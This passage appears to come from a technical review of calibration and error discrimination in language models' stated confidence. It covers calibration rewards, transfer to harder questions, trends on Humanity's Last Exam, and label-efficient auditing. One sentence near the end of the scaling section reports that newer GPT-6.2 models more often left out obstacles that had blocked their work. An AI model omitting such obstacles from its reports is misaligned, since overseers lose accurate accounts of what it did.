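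Consistency can still be useful to a reviewer, as its correlation of 0.81 with accuracy suggests, but its value depends on how often a model's consistent answers are right. Suppose that on familiar questions 90% of a model's consistent answers and 40% of its inconsistent ones are right, and the model learns to report these figures. On a harder task, the shares might fall to 50% and 20% while the model still reports 90% and 40%. Its confidence would still rank the two groups correctly, but half the answers it rates at 90% would be wrong. A reviewer who checked only the low-confidence answers would miss all of those errors. Consistent errors would also be a problem for trust functions, which use a strong model's confidence to find a weak supervisor's wrong labels.

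The experiment did not test harder questions directly. The researchers chose held-out topics on which the models were about as accurate as on the training topics (54% and 55% on the medical questions, for example). Accuracy varied between datasets, but the researchers analysed the similarity of the questions, not their difficulty. The models were also small and did not write out their reasoning. Written reasoning might have exposed some of their confident mistakes.

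### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on whether the answer is correct, training does not reward the model for reporting its confidence accurately.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a method called RLCR, which adds a reward for calibration. The model states a confidence c after its answer and receives

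$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards correct answers, and the second is the penalty used in the Brier score.

Suppose that, given everything the model can tell about its answer, the answer has a probability p of being correct. The penalty is (1 − c)² if it is correct and c² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

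The last term does not depend on c, so the penalty is smallest, and the reward largest, when c equals p. If p is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 at a confidence of 0.6 and about 0.36 at a confidence of 0.95.

The first term in the reward is also necessary. Without it, a model could avoid any penalty by giving wrong answers with a confidence of zero. With both terms, a model that is right with probability p and reports p has an expected reward of p − p(1 − p), which equals p². This grows with p, so more accurate answers still increase the reward.

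However, the reward can teach a model to separate right answers from wrong ones only if the model has some information that distinguishes them. Without such information, a model gets the smallest penalty by always stating its average accuracy, which gives an ECE near zero and an AUROC of 0.5. *CALIBER* reports nearly this result for a model with 30 billion parameters, trained with a similar reward to state its confidence before reasoning. On mathematics problems like those in its training data, the model had an ECE of 2.3% and an AUROC of 0.508. A model like this will be badly overconfident when its questions become harder.

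### Why confidence stays bunched at high values

Wang and colleagues found a less extreme version of this problem when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLCR. Accuracy fell by 39.1 percentage points, from about 91% on the competition problems in MATH-500 to about 52% on the harder MinervaMath, but mean confidence fell by only 9.7 points. This implies a k of about 0.25 in the shrinkage formula. The model was slightly underconfident on MATH-500 and overconfident by 23 points on MinervaMath, so the calibration reward had not removed the hard-easy effect.

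The researchers trace this to the model's confidence values before training, which were nearly all high. During reinforcement learning, the model samples a group of answers to each question, and training favours those that earn more reward than the group's average. Training can therefore reinforce only confidence values that appear in the samples. If 0.3 almost never appears, training can rarely reinforce it, even where it would have earned more reward.

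They formalise this by treating each confidence value as an option that the model chooses with some probability. If the model states value i with probability π_i, the expected reward for that value is u_i, and the average reward is J, then the strength of the push towards value i is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

For example, suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right on a type of question, and it states a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of its answers and 0.3 in the other 1%. Under the formula, the push towards 0.3 is about 25 times weaker than if the model used the two values equally often. In a group of eight answers, there is a 92% chance that 0.3 never appears. The proof treats the rewards as fixed, but actual training rescales them within each group, so this is only a rough guide to how slowly a model would learn.

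The training curves support this account. Wang and colleagues tracked RLCR and two similar methods during training. ECE improved from 24–26% to 8–14%, but AUROC worsened from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The models became better calibrated on average by shifting between a few common confidence values, without learning which answers were wrong.

On eight separate mathematics tests, RLCR training raised the model's average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82. The paper does not explain why these results are more favourable than the training curves. On MinervaMath, the training made the model's confidence more realistic (ECE fell from 47.7% to 23.1%) but barely more useful for finding errors (AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.62).

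*CALIBER* describes a related failure. When the team trained a model to estimate its confidence before reasoning, together with several other goals, the estimates collapsed early to a handful of values and never recovered. They solved this by training that estimate alone first, for 400 of the 500 training steps in the smaller of their two models.

### Teaching a wider range of confidence first

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, gives the model practice with the full range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. It works as follows:

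1. The model answers each training question 50 times, and a program marks the answers.
2. The researchers replace the confidence in each answer with the average of two numbers: the share of the 50 answers that were correct, and 1 or 0 for whether this particular answer was correct.
3. They select an equal number of answers for each confidence value. Without this step, 61% of the values would be exactly 0 or 1.
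4. They train the model to state the new confidence for all the selected answers, but to imitate the reasoning only in the correct ones.

If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, its correct answers to that question receive a confidence of 0.8 and its wrong answers 0.3. The average confidence over all its attempts is 0.6, so the values reflect the question's difficulty and also separate right answers from wrong ones.

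The researchers tried CalibSFT with five reinforcement learning methods. On average, it improved ECE and AUROC for all five, both on mathematics and on general tests unlike the training data. The table shows some of the results for RLCR. The accuracy figures are for RLCR without CalibSFT, which changed accuracy only modestly on most of these tests.

| Test | Type of question | Accuracy | ECE, RLCR alone | ECE, with CalibSFT | AUROC, RLCR alone | AUROC, with CalibSFT |
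|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | 90.8% | 7.5% | 3.9% | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| MinervaMath | Mathematics | 51.8% | 23.1% | 12.0% | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| AIME 2026 | Mathematics | 47.8% | 23.2% | 12.0% | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| HotpotQA | Linked facts | 65.8% | 19.8% | 10.9% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 55.2% | 23.3% | 10.7% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| NQOpen | Search queries | 23.3% | 52.4% | 30.9% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
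| PopQA | Facts about named things | 21.3% | 47.9% | 32.2% | 0.77 | 0.77 |

CalibSFT improved calibration on every test in the table, but ECE remained above 30% on the two tests where the model answered less than a quarter of the questions correctly. On NQOpen, ECE fell from 52.4% to 30.9%, so stated confidence was still a very poor guide to accuracy.

Error discrimination improved mostly in mathematics, the subject of the training data. AUROC barely changed on the four factual tests in the table. AUROC also depended little on how often the model failed. MinervaMath and AIME 2026 were about equally hard for the model, but before CalibSFT its AUROC was 0.62 on one and 0.94 on the other. The model was far too confident on NQOpen, but its confidence still ranked its answers better there than on HotpotQA, where it was right nearly three times as often.

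CalibSFT works best in combination with reinforcement learning. On its own, it lowered average AUROC on the general tests from 0.66 to 0.61.

The practical gain for a reviewer was limited. Wang and colleagues set thresholds meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 20%, with a statistical guarantee. On the general tests, the system could not accept any answers under this standard with RLCR alone. With CalibSFT, it could accept 20.3% of them, compared with 54.5% for a perfect ranking. They fitted each threshold on checked questions from the same collection of tests, so these figures do not show how a threshold fitted on easier questions would perform.

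### Transfer to different tasks

A new task can be unfamiliar without being harder, and some studies of transfer mainly test unfamiliarity. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026), for example, tests whether a model's activations before it answers can predict how confident a probe will be afterwards. The probe is trained to predict from the activations after the answer whether the answer is correct. A second predictor is trained to match the probe's estimates using only the activations from before the answer. Because the probe needs a generated answer, its estimates take more than twice as much compute as the second predictor's.

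Kale used five open-weight models and nine datasets covering factual recall, logic and mathematics. On factual recall, an ordinary probe applied before the answer had an AUROC of 0.696, the imitating predictor had 0.731, and the probe applied after the answer had 0.756. The gains on mathematics were smaller.

The imitating predictor kept its advantage over the ordinary probe on new datasets from the same domain, though both became less well calibrated. With 500 training examples, the imitating predictor's ECE averaged about 19% on the dataset it was trained on and 27% on a new dataset from the same domain. The ordinary probe's ECE rose by the same amount, from about 23% to 31%. When the domain changed, such as from factual recall to mathematics, the imitating predictor had no consistent advantage.

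Kale selected the questions so that each model answered between 35% and 65% of them correctly in every dataset. The unfamiliar datasets therefore could not be much harder than the familiar ones, but the predictors still lost calibration on them.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence as a number. They sampled a model's answers to each question repeatedly and measured how much the answers agreed. They then looked up how often answers with that much agreement were correct, and trained the model to state that figure. Afterwards the model could give its confidence in a single response.

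Training made the model's reported confidence much more reliable on new questions from the same datasets. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell from 75% to 4% and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Its accuracy on the training domains did not change significantly, so better answers do not explain the improvement. The gains were smaller on questions about medicine, law and common misconceptions. These tests differed from the training data in subject and format, and the comparison was not designed to vary difficulty.

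This method teaches a model to report how consistent its answers are, rescaled to match its accuracy on the training questions. If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, the method will therefore train it to state high confidence in that answer, which is the same weakness that Yax and colleagues found.

Steyvers and colleagues tested a second form of confidence, in which the model chooses which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly. Training on one form did not reliably improve the other, though training on both together produced broader gains. The models seem to have learned something partly specific to the way the question was asked, since a general sense of their own reliability should have helped with both forms. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' finding that confidence in one format poorly predicts confidence in another.

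### Transfer to harder tasks

Wang and colleagues' comparison of MATH-500 and MinervaMath comes closest to testing difficulty alone, because both test mathematics. Their factual tests also changed the subject matter, and the model was much less accurate on several of them.

*CALIBER* has the same combination. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with numerical answers, then tested them on graduate-level science (GPQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and difficult factual questions (SimpleQA). All three were harder for the models than the mathematics.

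The model is trained to report confidence twice. Before reasoning, it predicts what share of its attempts at the question would succeed (capability confidence). After answering, it predicts whether that particular answer is correct (response confidence). The table shows response confidence. "Before" refers to a version of the model that had only learned to state confidence in the right format.

| Model | Test | Accuracy after training | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
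|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Mathematics | 78.0% | 20.8% | 2.8% | 0.644 | 0.806 |
| 7B | GPQA | 38.2% | 41.9% | 9.3% | 0.584 | 0.585 |
| 7B | TriviaQA | 63.0% | 27.6% | 8.2% | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| 7B | SimpleQA | 5.0% | 72.0% | 29.6% | 0.592 | 0.669 |
| 30B | Mathematics | 81.7% | 13.7% | 2.2% | 0.609 | 0.797 |
| 30B | GPQA | 58.0% | 24.8% | 2.5% | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| 30B | TriviaQA | 57.0% | 29.8% | 11.1% | 0.597 | 0.857 |
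| 30B | SimpleQA | 4.9% | 88.7% | 39.9% | 0.583 | 0.673 |

Calibration improved greatly on every test, and the 30B model was almost as well calibrated on graduate-level science as on mathematics, which is encouraging for transfer. However, although the 7B model's ECE on GPQA fell by more than three quarters, its AUROC stayed at about 0.58, so the training would have barely helped a reviewer find its errors.

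The choice of targets mattered most on unfamiliar tasks. Swapping the two targets made the 7B model slightly better calibrated on mathematics (an ECE of 2.4% against 2.8%), but it made both sizes of model worse calibrated on all three new tests. On SimpleQA, the swap raised the 7B model's ECE from 29.6% to 52.9%. A developer who compared the two versions only on familiar mathematics could easily have chosen the one that transferred worse.

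Answering a question gave the models a little more information about whether they were right. On the unfamiliar tests, the 7B model's confidence rose by an average of 5 percentage points between the first and second estimates when its answer was correct and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

Accuracy dropped by far the most on SimpleQA. If nearly all the remaining calibration error there was overconfidence, which is likely when only 5% of answers are right, the 7B model's mean confidence was about 35%. Between mathematics and SimpleQA, its confidence fell by roughly 43 points while its accuracy fell by 73, which implies a k of about 0.6. The same calculation gives about 0.5 for the 30B model. The 30B model had better error discrimination on science and trivia, but its ECE on SimpleQA was 10 points higher than the 7B model's.

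## How calibration and error discrimination change with model capability

More capable models are usually better calibrated, but much of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, with little change in how confident the models are. A model that is always about 90% confident becomes better calibrated as its accuracy rises toward 90%. It will be overconfident again on questions it often gets wrong.

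*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) cites six studies from 2021 to 2025 that report better calibration in larger models, including the one by Kadavath and colleagues.

### Accuracy rising towards a fixed level of confidence

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven open-weight models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80 and 100 on both sets. Larger models had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) because their accuracy was closer to this range.

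The table shows the five Qwen2.5 models. The "ceiling" columns give the sum of accuracy and ECE. Mean confidence cannot exceed this sum, and equals it if the model is overconfident at every level of confidence.

| Size | ARC: accuracy | ARC: ECE | ARC: ceiling | TruthfulQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: ECE | TruthfulQA: ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.7% | 49.7% | 83.4% | 22.4% | 63.1% | 85.5% |
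| 1.5B | 66.5% | 21.0% | 87.5% | 42.9% | 41.2% | 84.1% |
| 3B | 75.0% | 22.9% | 97.9% | 59.0% | 38.9% | 97.9% |
| 7B | 87.9% | 4.3% | 92.2% | 69.2% | 21.1% | 90.3% |
| 14B | 91.8% | 2.3% | 94.1% | 78.5% | 12.9% | 91.4% |

Accuracy rose by more than 55 points on both ARC and TruthfulQA between the smallest and largest models. The ceiling rose by 11 points on ARC and 6 on TruthfulQA, so there is no sign that larger models became more cautious. Sun and colleagues similarly found that five larger models had much the same average confidence despite big differences in accuracy.

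If a model's confidence is nearly fixed, good calibration on one set of questions is weak evidence of good calibration on a harder set. Gemma 3 12B had an expected calibration error of 6.8% on ARC and 26.2% on TruthfulQA. Its accuracy was 22 points lower on TruthfulQA, but its confidence ceiling was only 3 points lower.

The pattern is weaker when researchers look beyond stated confidence. Xia and colleagues compared ten confidence methods on eleven models, with known sizes from 7 to 123 billion parameters, using four sets of factual questions. Their results for ECE, Brier score and AUROC mostly agreed with earlier work, but the improvements with size were weaker. They also introduced three measures, which test whether confidence stays the same when the prompt is reworded, stays the same across answers with the same meaning, and changes when the answer's meaning changes. Scores on these measures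 improved mildly with size, and often inconsistently across methods and models.

Xia and colleagues point out that many earlier studies considered only particular methods, such as token probability or verbalised confidence. Another likely reason is that several of the ten methods are trained on answers checked for correctness, which ties their average confidence to accuracy at any model size. One of these, P(IK), is trained to predict from the question whether the model will answer correctly. Its average ECE was 0.06 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.08 on PopQA, a set of questions about named entities. Verbalised confidence was much worse calibrated on PopQA, with an average ECE of 0.61 compared with 0.15 on SciQ, but it ranked answers about as well on both sets, with an AUROC of 0.64 on SciQ and 0.66 on PopQA.

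### Why temperature scaling fails at low accuracy

Very high stated confidence can also defeat a standard correction. When Shen applies temperature scaling to a stated confidence c, the formula is

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A confidence of 90% becomes about 55% when the temperature T is 10 and 51% when T is 100, but no value of T can bring it below 50%. If a model's confidence is always above 50% and its accuracy is below 50%, its ECE must therefore stay above 50% minus its accuracy. Eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set ended close to this limit.

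Platt scaling, another common correction, avoids the problem by adding a constant b that can shift confidence below one half:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(a\log\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right)$$

For Gemma 3 1B on ARC, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 68.7% to 26.2%, and Platt scaling reduced it to 3.0%. AUROC stayed at 0.516 with both methods, so the corrected confidence was still almost useless for finding errors.

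The right correction also depended heavily on the benchmark. The best T for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC, which left the model's confidence almost unchanged, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA.

### Successive models on Humanity's Last Exam

Researchers can use Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to compare successive generations of models on the same hard questions. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built it from 2,500 expert-level questions in dozens of subjects. They sent a question to human reviewers only if leading models of the time had failed it.

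Each model states a confidence from 0% to 100% with its answer. The benchmark reports the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin before averaging:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is at least as large as the ECE for the same bins. It is also at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy.

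The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report calibration errors for eight models in the benchmark's published paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. GPT-5 had an error of 50%, and the other seven ranged from 72% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 89% for GPT-4o.

A model's calibration error can fall because its answers improve or because its confidence drops. A model that is 95% sure of every answer has a calibration error of about 95% minus its accuracy, so if its accuracy rises from 5% to 45%, its error falls from 90% to 50% with no change in confidence. If a model's reported error is well below 95% minus its accuracy, its mean confidence must be below 95%.

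The table applies this to three companies' models. In each group, the results for the last model come from Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces Scale AI's results as of 1 May 2026, and the rest come from the published paper. The ceiling on mean confidence is again accuracy plus the reported error.

| Model | Accuracy | Reported error | Error if always 95% sure | Ceiling on mean confidence |
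|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% | 92% | 92% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% | 87% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38% | 51% | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88% | 90% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% | 73% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51% | 49% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% | 91% | 88% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75% | 87% | 83% |
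| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47% | 59% | 83% |

The Gemini models fit the fixed-confidence explanation closely. Their calibration error fell by 37 points while accuracy rose by 42, so higher accuracy could account for the whole improvement. Between Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.7, accuracy rose by 28 points and calibration error fell by the same amount. OpenAI's models differ, as GPT-5's calibration error was 20 points lower than a constant confidence of 95% would have produced, so its confidence was lower.

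The ceiling is approximate, and actual confidence may be well below it. When a model is far too confident in some answers and about right in others, its RMS error can be much larger than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so a high ceiling does not prove that confidence has stayed the same.

The wider leaderboard shows the same pattern. In August 2025, the most accurate model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* had 25.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 50%. By late November 2026, the leading model on the successor leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39%. Among the models with a published calibration error on the November list, the ten most accurate averaged 42.2% accuracy and 44.1% calibration error, while the ten least accurate averaged 4.6% and 83.3%. The top group's accuracy was 38 points higher and its calibration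 error 39 points lower, which is almost exactly the difference expected if both groups had the same average confidence.

Individual models vary widely around these averages, and capability does not determine how well a model is calibrated. The second most accurate model in November had an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy and a calibration error of 51%.

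The benchmark's question selection probably exaggerates the improvement over time. Its questions were chosen because models failed them, which makes overconfidence look worse, just as surprising quiz questions do for people. The effect is larger for the older models used in the selection than for later ones. Wrong reference answers can also make confident models look worse than they are.

Calibration figures for the newest models are harder to find than accuracy figures. The November list gives Claude Sonnet 5.5 an accuracy of 46.1% but no calibration error. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* also gives only accuracy, such as 53.2% for Gemini 4 Argon, in its October 2026 summary of HLE-Diamond, a refined version of HLE with 1,000 questions. On other tests, some late-2026 models do lower their confidence on harder questions, such as the satellite questions in *EarthRecord*, so the pattern on HLE may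 not hold for these models.

### Lower confidence that carries little information

OpenAI's o3 shows that a model can become less confident without getting much better at judging its answers. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the mean confidence of four reasoning models and calculated the error each would have had if it had given each answer a random confidence from 0 to 100.

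| Model | Accuracy on HLE | Mean confidence | RMS error | RMS error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |

Random confidence did much better than the first three models because it averages about 50%, and these models were far more confident than that. The difference between o3 and random confidence was not statistically significant. The confidence values from o3 were spread almost evenly across the scale, and Han and colleagues saw no strong relationship between confidence and accuracy in their plot.

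For all four models, the reported calibration error is slightly smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which should be impossible apart from rounding. For o1, the gap is 85 points and the reported error is 83. The ceilings in the earlier table could therefore be about three points too low.

The figures also show that a weak model can make many confident errors. o1's confidence averaged 93% overall, so even if it was 100% sure of every correct answer, its confidence in its wrong answers must have averaged about 92%. For o3, the same calculation gives at least 44%.

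Han and colleagues also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems that all four answered with over 96% accuracy. Mean confidence on these problems was 100% for o1 and o3-mini, 99% for o4-mini and 84% for o3. Comparing the two sets gives a k of about 0.1 for o1 and o3-mini, 0.3 for o4-mini and 0.4 for o3. The confidence of the newer models, o4-mini and o3, therefore responded more to difficulty, but o3 was also less confident in general and was underconfident on the easy problems.

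Some of that underconfidence came from the prompt. When the team asked o3 to explain its confidence score, its mean confidence on GSM8K rose to 90% and its RMS error fell from 24% to 9%, even though it didn't provide the explanation.

### Whether stronger models are better at spotting their errors

Lower calibration error does not necessarily mean better error discrimination. For example, the model with 46.5% accuracy and 20% calibration error on HLE could have got those figures by stating 66.5% confidence in every answer, right or wrong.

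Shen's results provide some direct evidence that discrimination improves with model size, at least for stated confidence in small models. The averages below cover ARC and TruthfulQA.

| Model size | Number of models | Average AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.5B | 4 | 0.50 | 0.48–0.53 |
| 3–4B | 3 | 0.53 | 0.47–0.55 |
| 7–8B | 2 | 0.55 | 0.52–0.58 |
| 12–14B | 2 | 0.61 | 0.51–0.66 |

The smallest models' confidence was no better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the largest models' confidence was only moderately informative. High accuracy didn't guarantee informative confidence. Gemma 3 12B got 89.2% of the ARC questions right with an AUROC of 0.509, but it got 67.1% of the TruthfulQA questions right with an AUROC of 0.640. The effect of size was also mixed for the two trained models in *CALIBER*.

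Better discrimination only modestly increased the number of answers that could be accepted without review. Shen used 200 checked questions from each set to look for confidence thresholds that would keep errors among accepted answers at or below 20%, with a statistical guarantee. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set qualified. One was Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, which could accept 99.8% of its answers with an 8.1% error rate. Accepting every answer would have given 8.2%, so the model's confidence contributed almost nothing. Confidence helped more on TruthfulQA, where accepting only 43.6% of the same model's answers lowered the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2%. No combination qualified at a 10% limit.

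AUROC is also difficult to compare between models of different ability. Xia and colleagues simulated a signal that knows the model's exact chance of success on each question but ignores the answer. With chances spread evenly from 0 to 1, its AUROC was 0.83. If the chances are instead spread evenly from 0 to some limit b, the AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{8 - 3b}{6(2 - b)}$$

For a weak model whose chances of answering correctly range from 0 to 0.2, a perfect estimate of difficulty gives an AUROC of 0.69. By symmetry, a strong model with chances between 0.8 and 1 also gets 0.69. As average accuracy rises from 10% to 50% to 90%, the AUROC of this perfect estimate would rise from 0.69 to 0.83 and then fall back to 0.69. A change in AUROC between model generations could therefore come from the spread of difficulty, with no change in how well the model estimates its own abilities. This probably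 doesn't explain the improvement in the Qwen models on ARC, where AUROC rose from 0.554 to 0.655 as accuracy went from 75.0% to 91.8%, since very high accuracy would tend to lower AUROC.

A more worrying possibility is that a stronger model mainly fixes the errors its predecessor was unsure about. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones with a confidence of 0.9, and 20 more wrong answers with a confidence of 0.5. Its successor gets those last 20 questions right and has a confidence of 0.9 in every answer.

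| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| ECE | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Errors found by reviewing the 20 least confident answers | 20 of 40 | 4 of 20 on average |
| Errors left among the other 80 answers | 20 | 16 on average |

In this invented example, the stronger model is more accurate and better calibrated, and fewer errors reach users. But its confidence no longer helps a reviewer find the remaining errors, because it makes all of them with high confidence. Shen's averages suggest the opposite pattern, although Gemma 3's AUROC on ARC fell from 0.544 at 4B to 0.509 at 12B, which shows that ranking can get worse as accuracy rises. There is too little evidence to say which pattern holds for the strongest models.

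Other signs a reviewer might use can also become less reliable in newer models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests these models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work.

### Longer reasoning

Models can also become more capable by reasoning longer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* grouped several reasoning models' answers by length and found that accuracy rose steadily with each doubling of length up to about 16,000 tokens, then fell. The comparison did not hold the questions fixed, so the longest answers may have come from the hardest questions.

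If confidence stays fixed, any gain in accuracy from longer reasoning would also improve calibration. Reasoning could help more directly if failed attempts at a hard question lowered a model's confidence. On LifeEval, confidence followed difficulty more closely in reasoning models than in chat models. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, was 96% confident on HLE and got 13.4% right. A better test would give one model the same questions with different limits on reasoning length, and report both AUROC and calibration error at each limit.

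## Measuring calibration when evaluators cannot check the answers

Researchers can measure calibration and error discrimination only if they know which answers are correct, but confidence would be most useful on tasks where nobody knows the correct answers yet. Several substitutes for an answer key can expose errors or estimate accuracy on such tasks, but each works only for certain kinds of question or relies on assumptions that evaluators cannot easily test.

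### The limits of confidence without answers

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves that confidence alone cannot reveal whether a model is calibrated. A model could receive the same questions, give the same answers and state the same confidence in two possible worlds, yet be calibrated in only one of them. A method that uses only the questions, answers and confidence must return the same estimate in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one.

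Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. Its ECE is 0 if 90% of the answers are correct and 0.9 if none are. An estimate of 0.45 is off by 0.45 in both cases, and any other estimate is further off in one of them, so no method can guarantee a smaller error without labels.

Wang gives a general limit of 0.5, but the limit is that high only if the model states a confidence of 0 or 1 for every answer. For a model that always says 0.5, the ECE must be between 0 and 0.5, so the limit is 0.25. The same argument applies to error discrimination. If every answer has a different confidence, the AUROC could be anything from 0 to 1, depending on which answers are right.

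This is a worst case, and Wang's claim that self-evaluation provides "zero information" about calibration is stronger than the proof supports. The proof treats any pattern of right and wrong answers as possible, but evaluators usually have some evidence about which patterns are likely. If the questions are sums, an evaluator can redo them. If the model's past answers given with 0.9 confidence were right 85% of the time, that is evidence about its new ones, as long as the new questions are similar. Wang also applies the result to AI judges of any ability, but it holds only for judges with no independent way to tell right answers from wrong ones. A judge that can solve the problems can label the answers, though some labels will be wrong.

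Wang's own data show that confidence can be informative about correctness. On MMLU, the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.55 to 0.95 across three models. Confidence was mostly not significantly correlated with the size of the calibration gap, which Wang presents as support for the theorem. The lack of significant correlation is weak evidence, because several of the reported p-values match correlations calculated from only three to five groups of answers.

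### How many answers an audit must check

Sometimes evaluators can check answers, but only slowly and at great expense. The number of answers they need to check to estimate the expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the model's error rate ε, the precision δ they want in the estimate, and how quickly the calibration gap can change with confidence.

Suppose an auditor checks m randomly chosen answers and sorts them into B bins by confidence. If the gap can change by at most L per unit of confidence, it can vary by up to L/B within a bin, and averaging hides this variation. Each bin also contains only about m/B checked answers, so its measured accuracy has a random error of roughly √(εB/m). More bins reduce the first problem and worsen the second. The best compromise gives

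$$\delta \approx \left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m \approx \frac{L\varepsilon}{\delta^3}$$

Doubling the precision therefore takes eight times as many labels. The formula omits a constant and a possible logarithmic factor, so it shows how the number of labels grows but not exactly how many are needed.

At a fixed precision, an audit needs fewer labels when errors are rarer. With L = 1 and δ = 0.02, the formula gives 12,500 labels at an error rate of 10% and 1,250 at 1%. But a precision of 0.02 is of little use for a model that is wrong only 1% of the time, since the possible error in the estimate is twice the error rate. If the auditor wants δ to be half the error rate, the number of labels rises steeply as the model improves. The table shows the number needed when L = 1.

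| Error rate | Precision wanted | Random sample (Lε/δ³) | Chosen sample (ε/δ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 800 | 40 |
| 5% | 0.025 | 3,200 | 80 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 80,000 | 400 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 8,000,000 | 4,000 |

The last column shows what an auditor could gain by choosing which answers to check. In Wang's method, the auditor first checks a few answers at each confidence level to learn whether the model is overconfident or underconfident there. The auditor then uses the remaining checks to measure the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Once the direction of the gap at each level is clear, random errors at different levels partly cancel out.

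However, Wang's proof of this saving wrongly assumes that the calibration gap can stay near zero only over a narrow range of confidence. L limits only how fast the gap can change, so the gap could be near zero everywhere. The saving is therefore unproven for models that are close to calibrated. Wang also tested the method on three models, but their ECE was between 74% and 96% of their error rate, as one would expect if they were nearly certain of most answers. ε/δ² is still useful as a minimum, since Wang shows that no method can work with substantially fewer labels in the worst case.

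Auditing a review threshold is simpler than measuring calibration, because the auditor only needs to know what share of the answers above the threshold are wrong. To be 95% sure this share is below 1%, the auditor would have to check about 300 randomly chosen answers and find no errors. For 0.1%, the number is about 3,000.

### How wrong reference answers distort the results

Even when an answer key exists, mistakes in it can make a model look better or worse calibrated than it is. Let a be the model's true accuracy, f the share of its right answers that graders reject, and g the share of its wrong answers that they accept. Its measured accuracy is

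$$a' = a(1-f) + (1-a)g$$

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. If 20% of the reference answers are wrong at random, about 20% of the model's right answers are marked wrong and 20% of its wrong answers are marked right, so it scores 74%. It appears overconfident by 16 points even though it is perfectly calibrated. If graders instead accept every right answer and half the wrong ones, the model scores 95% and appears slightly underconfident. With the same lenient graders, a model that is right only 80% of the time would score 90%, so a confidence of 0.9 would look perfectly calibrated.

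Random mistakes in the answer key can distort measured error discrimination even more. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and is more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, so its true AUROC is 1. If 20% of the labels are reversed at random, 18 of every 26 answers marked wrong are actually right, and the measured AUROC falls to 0.64.

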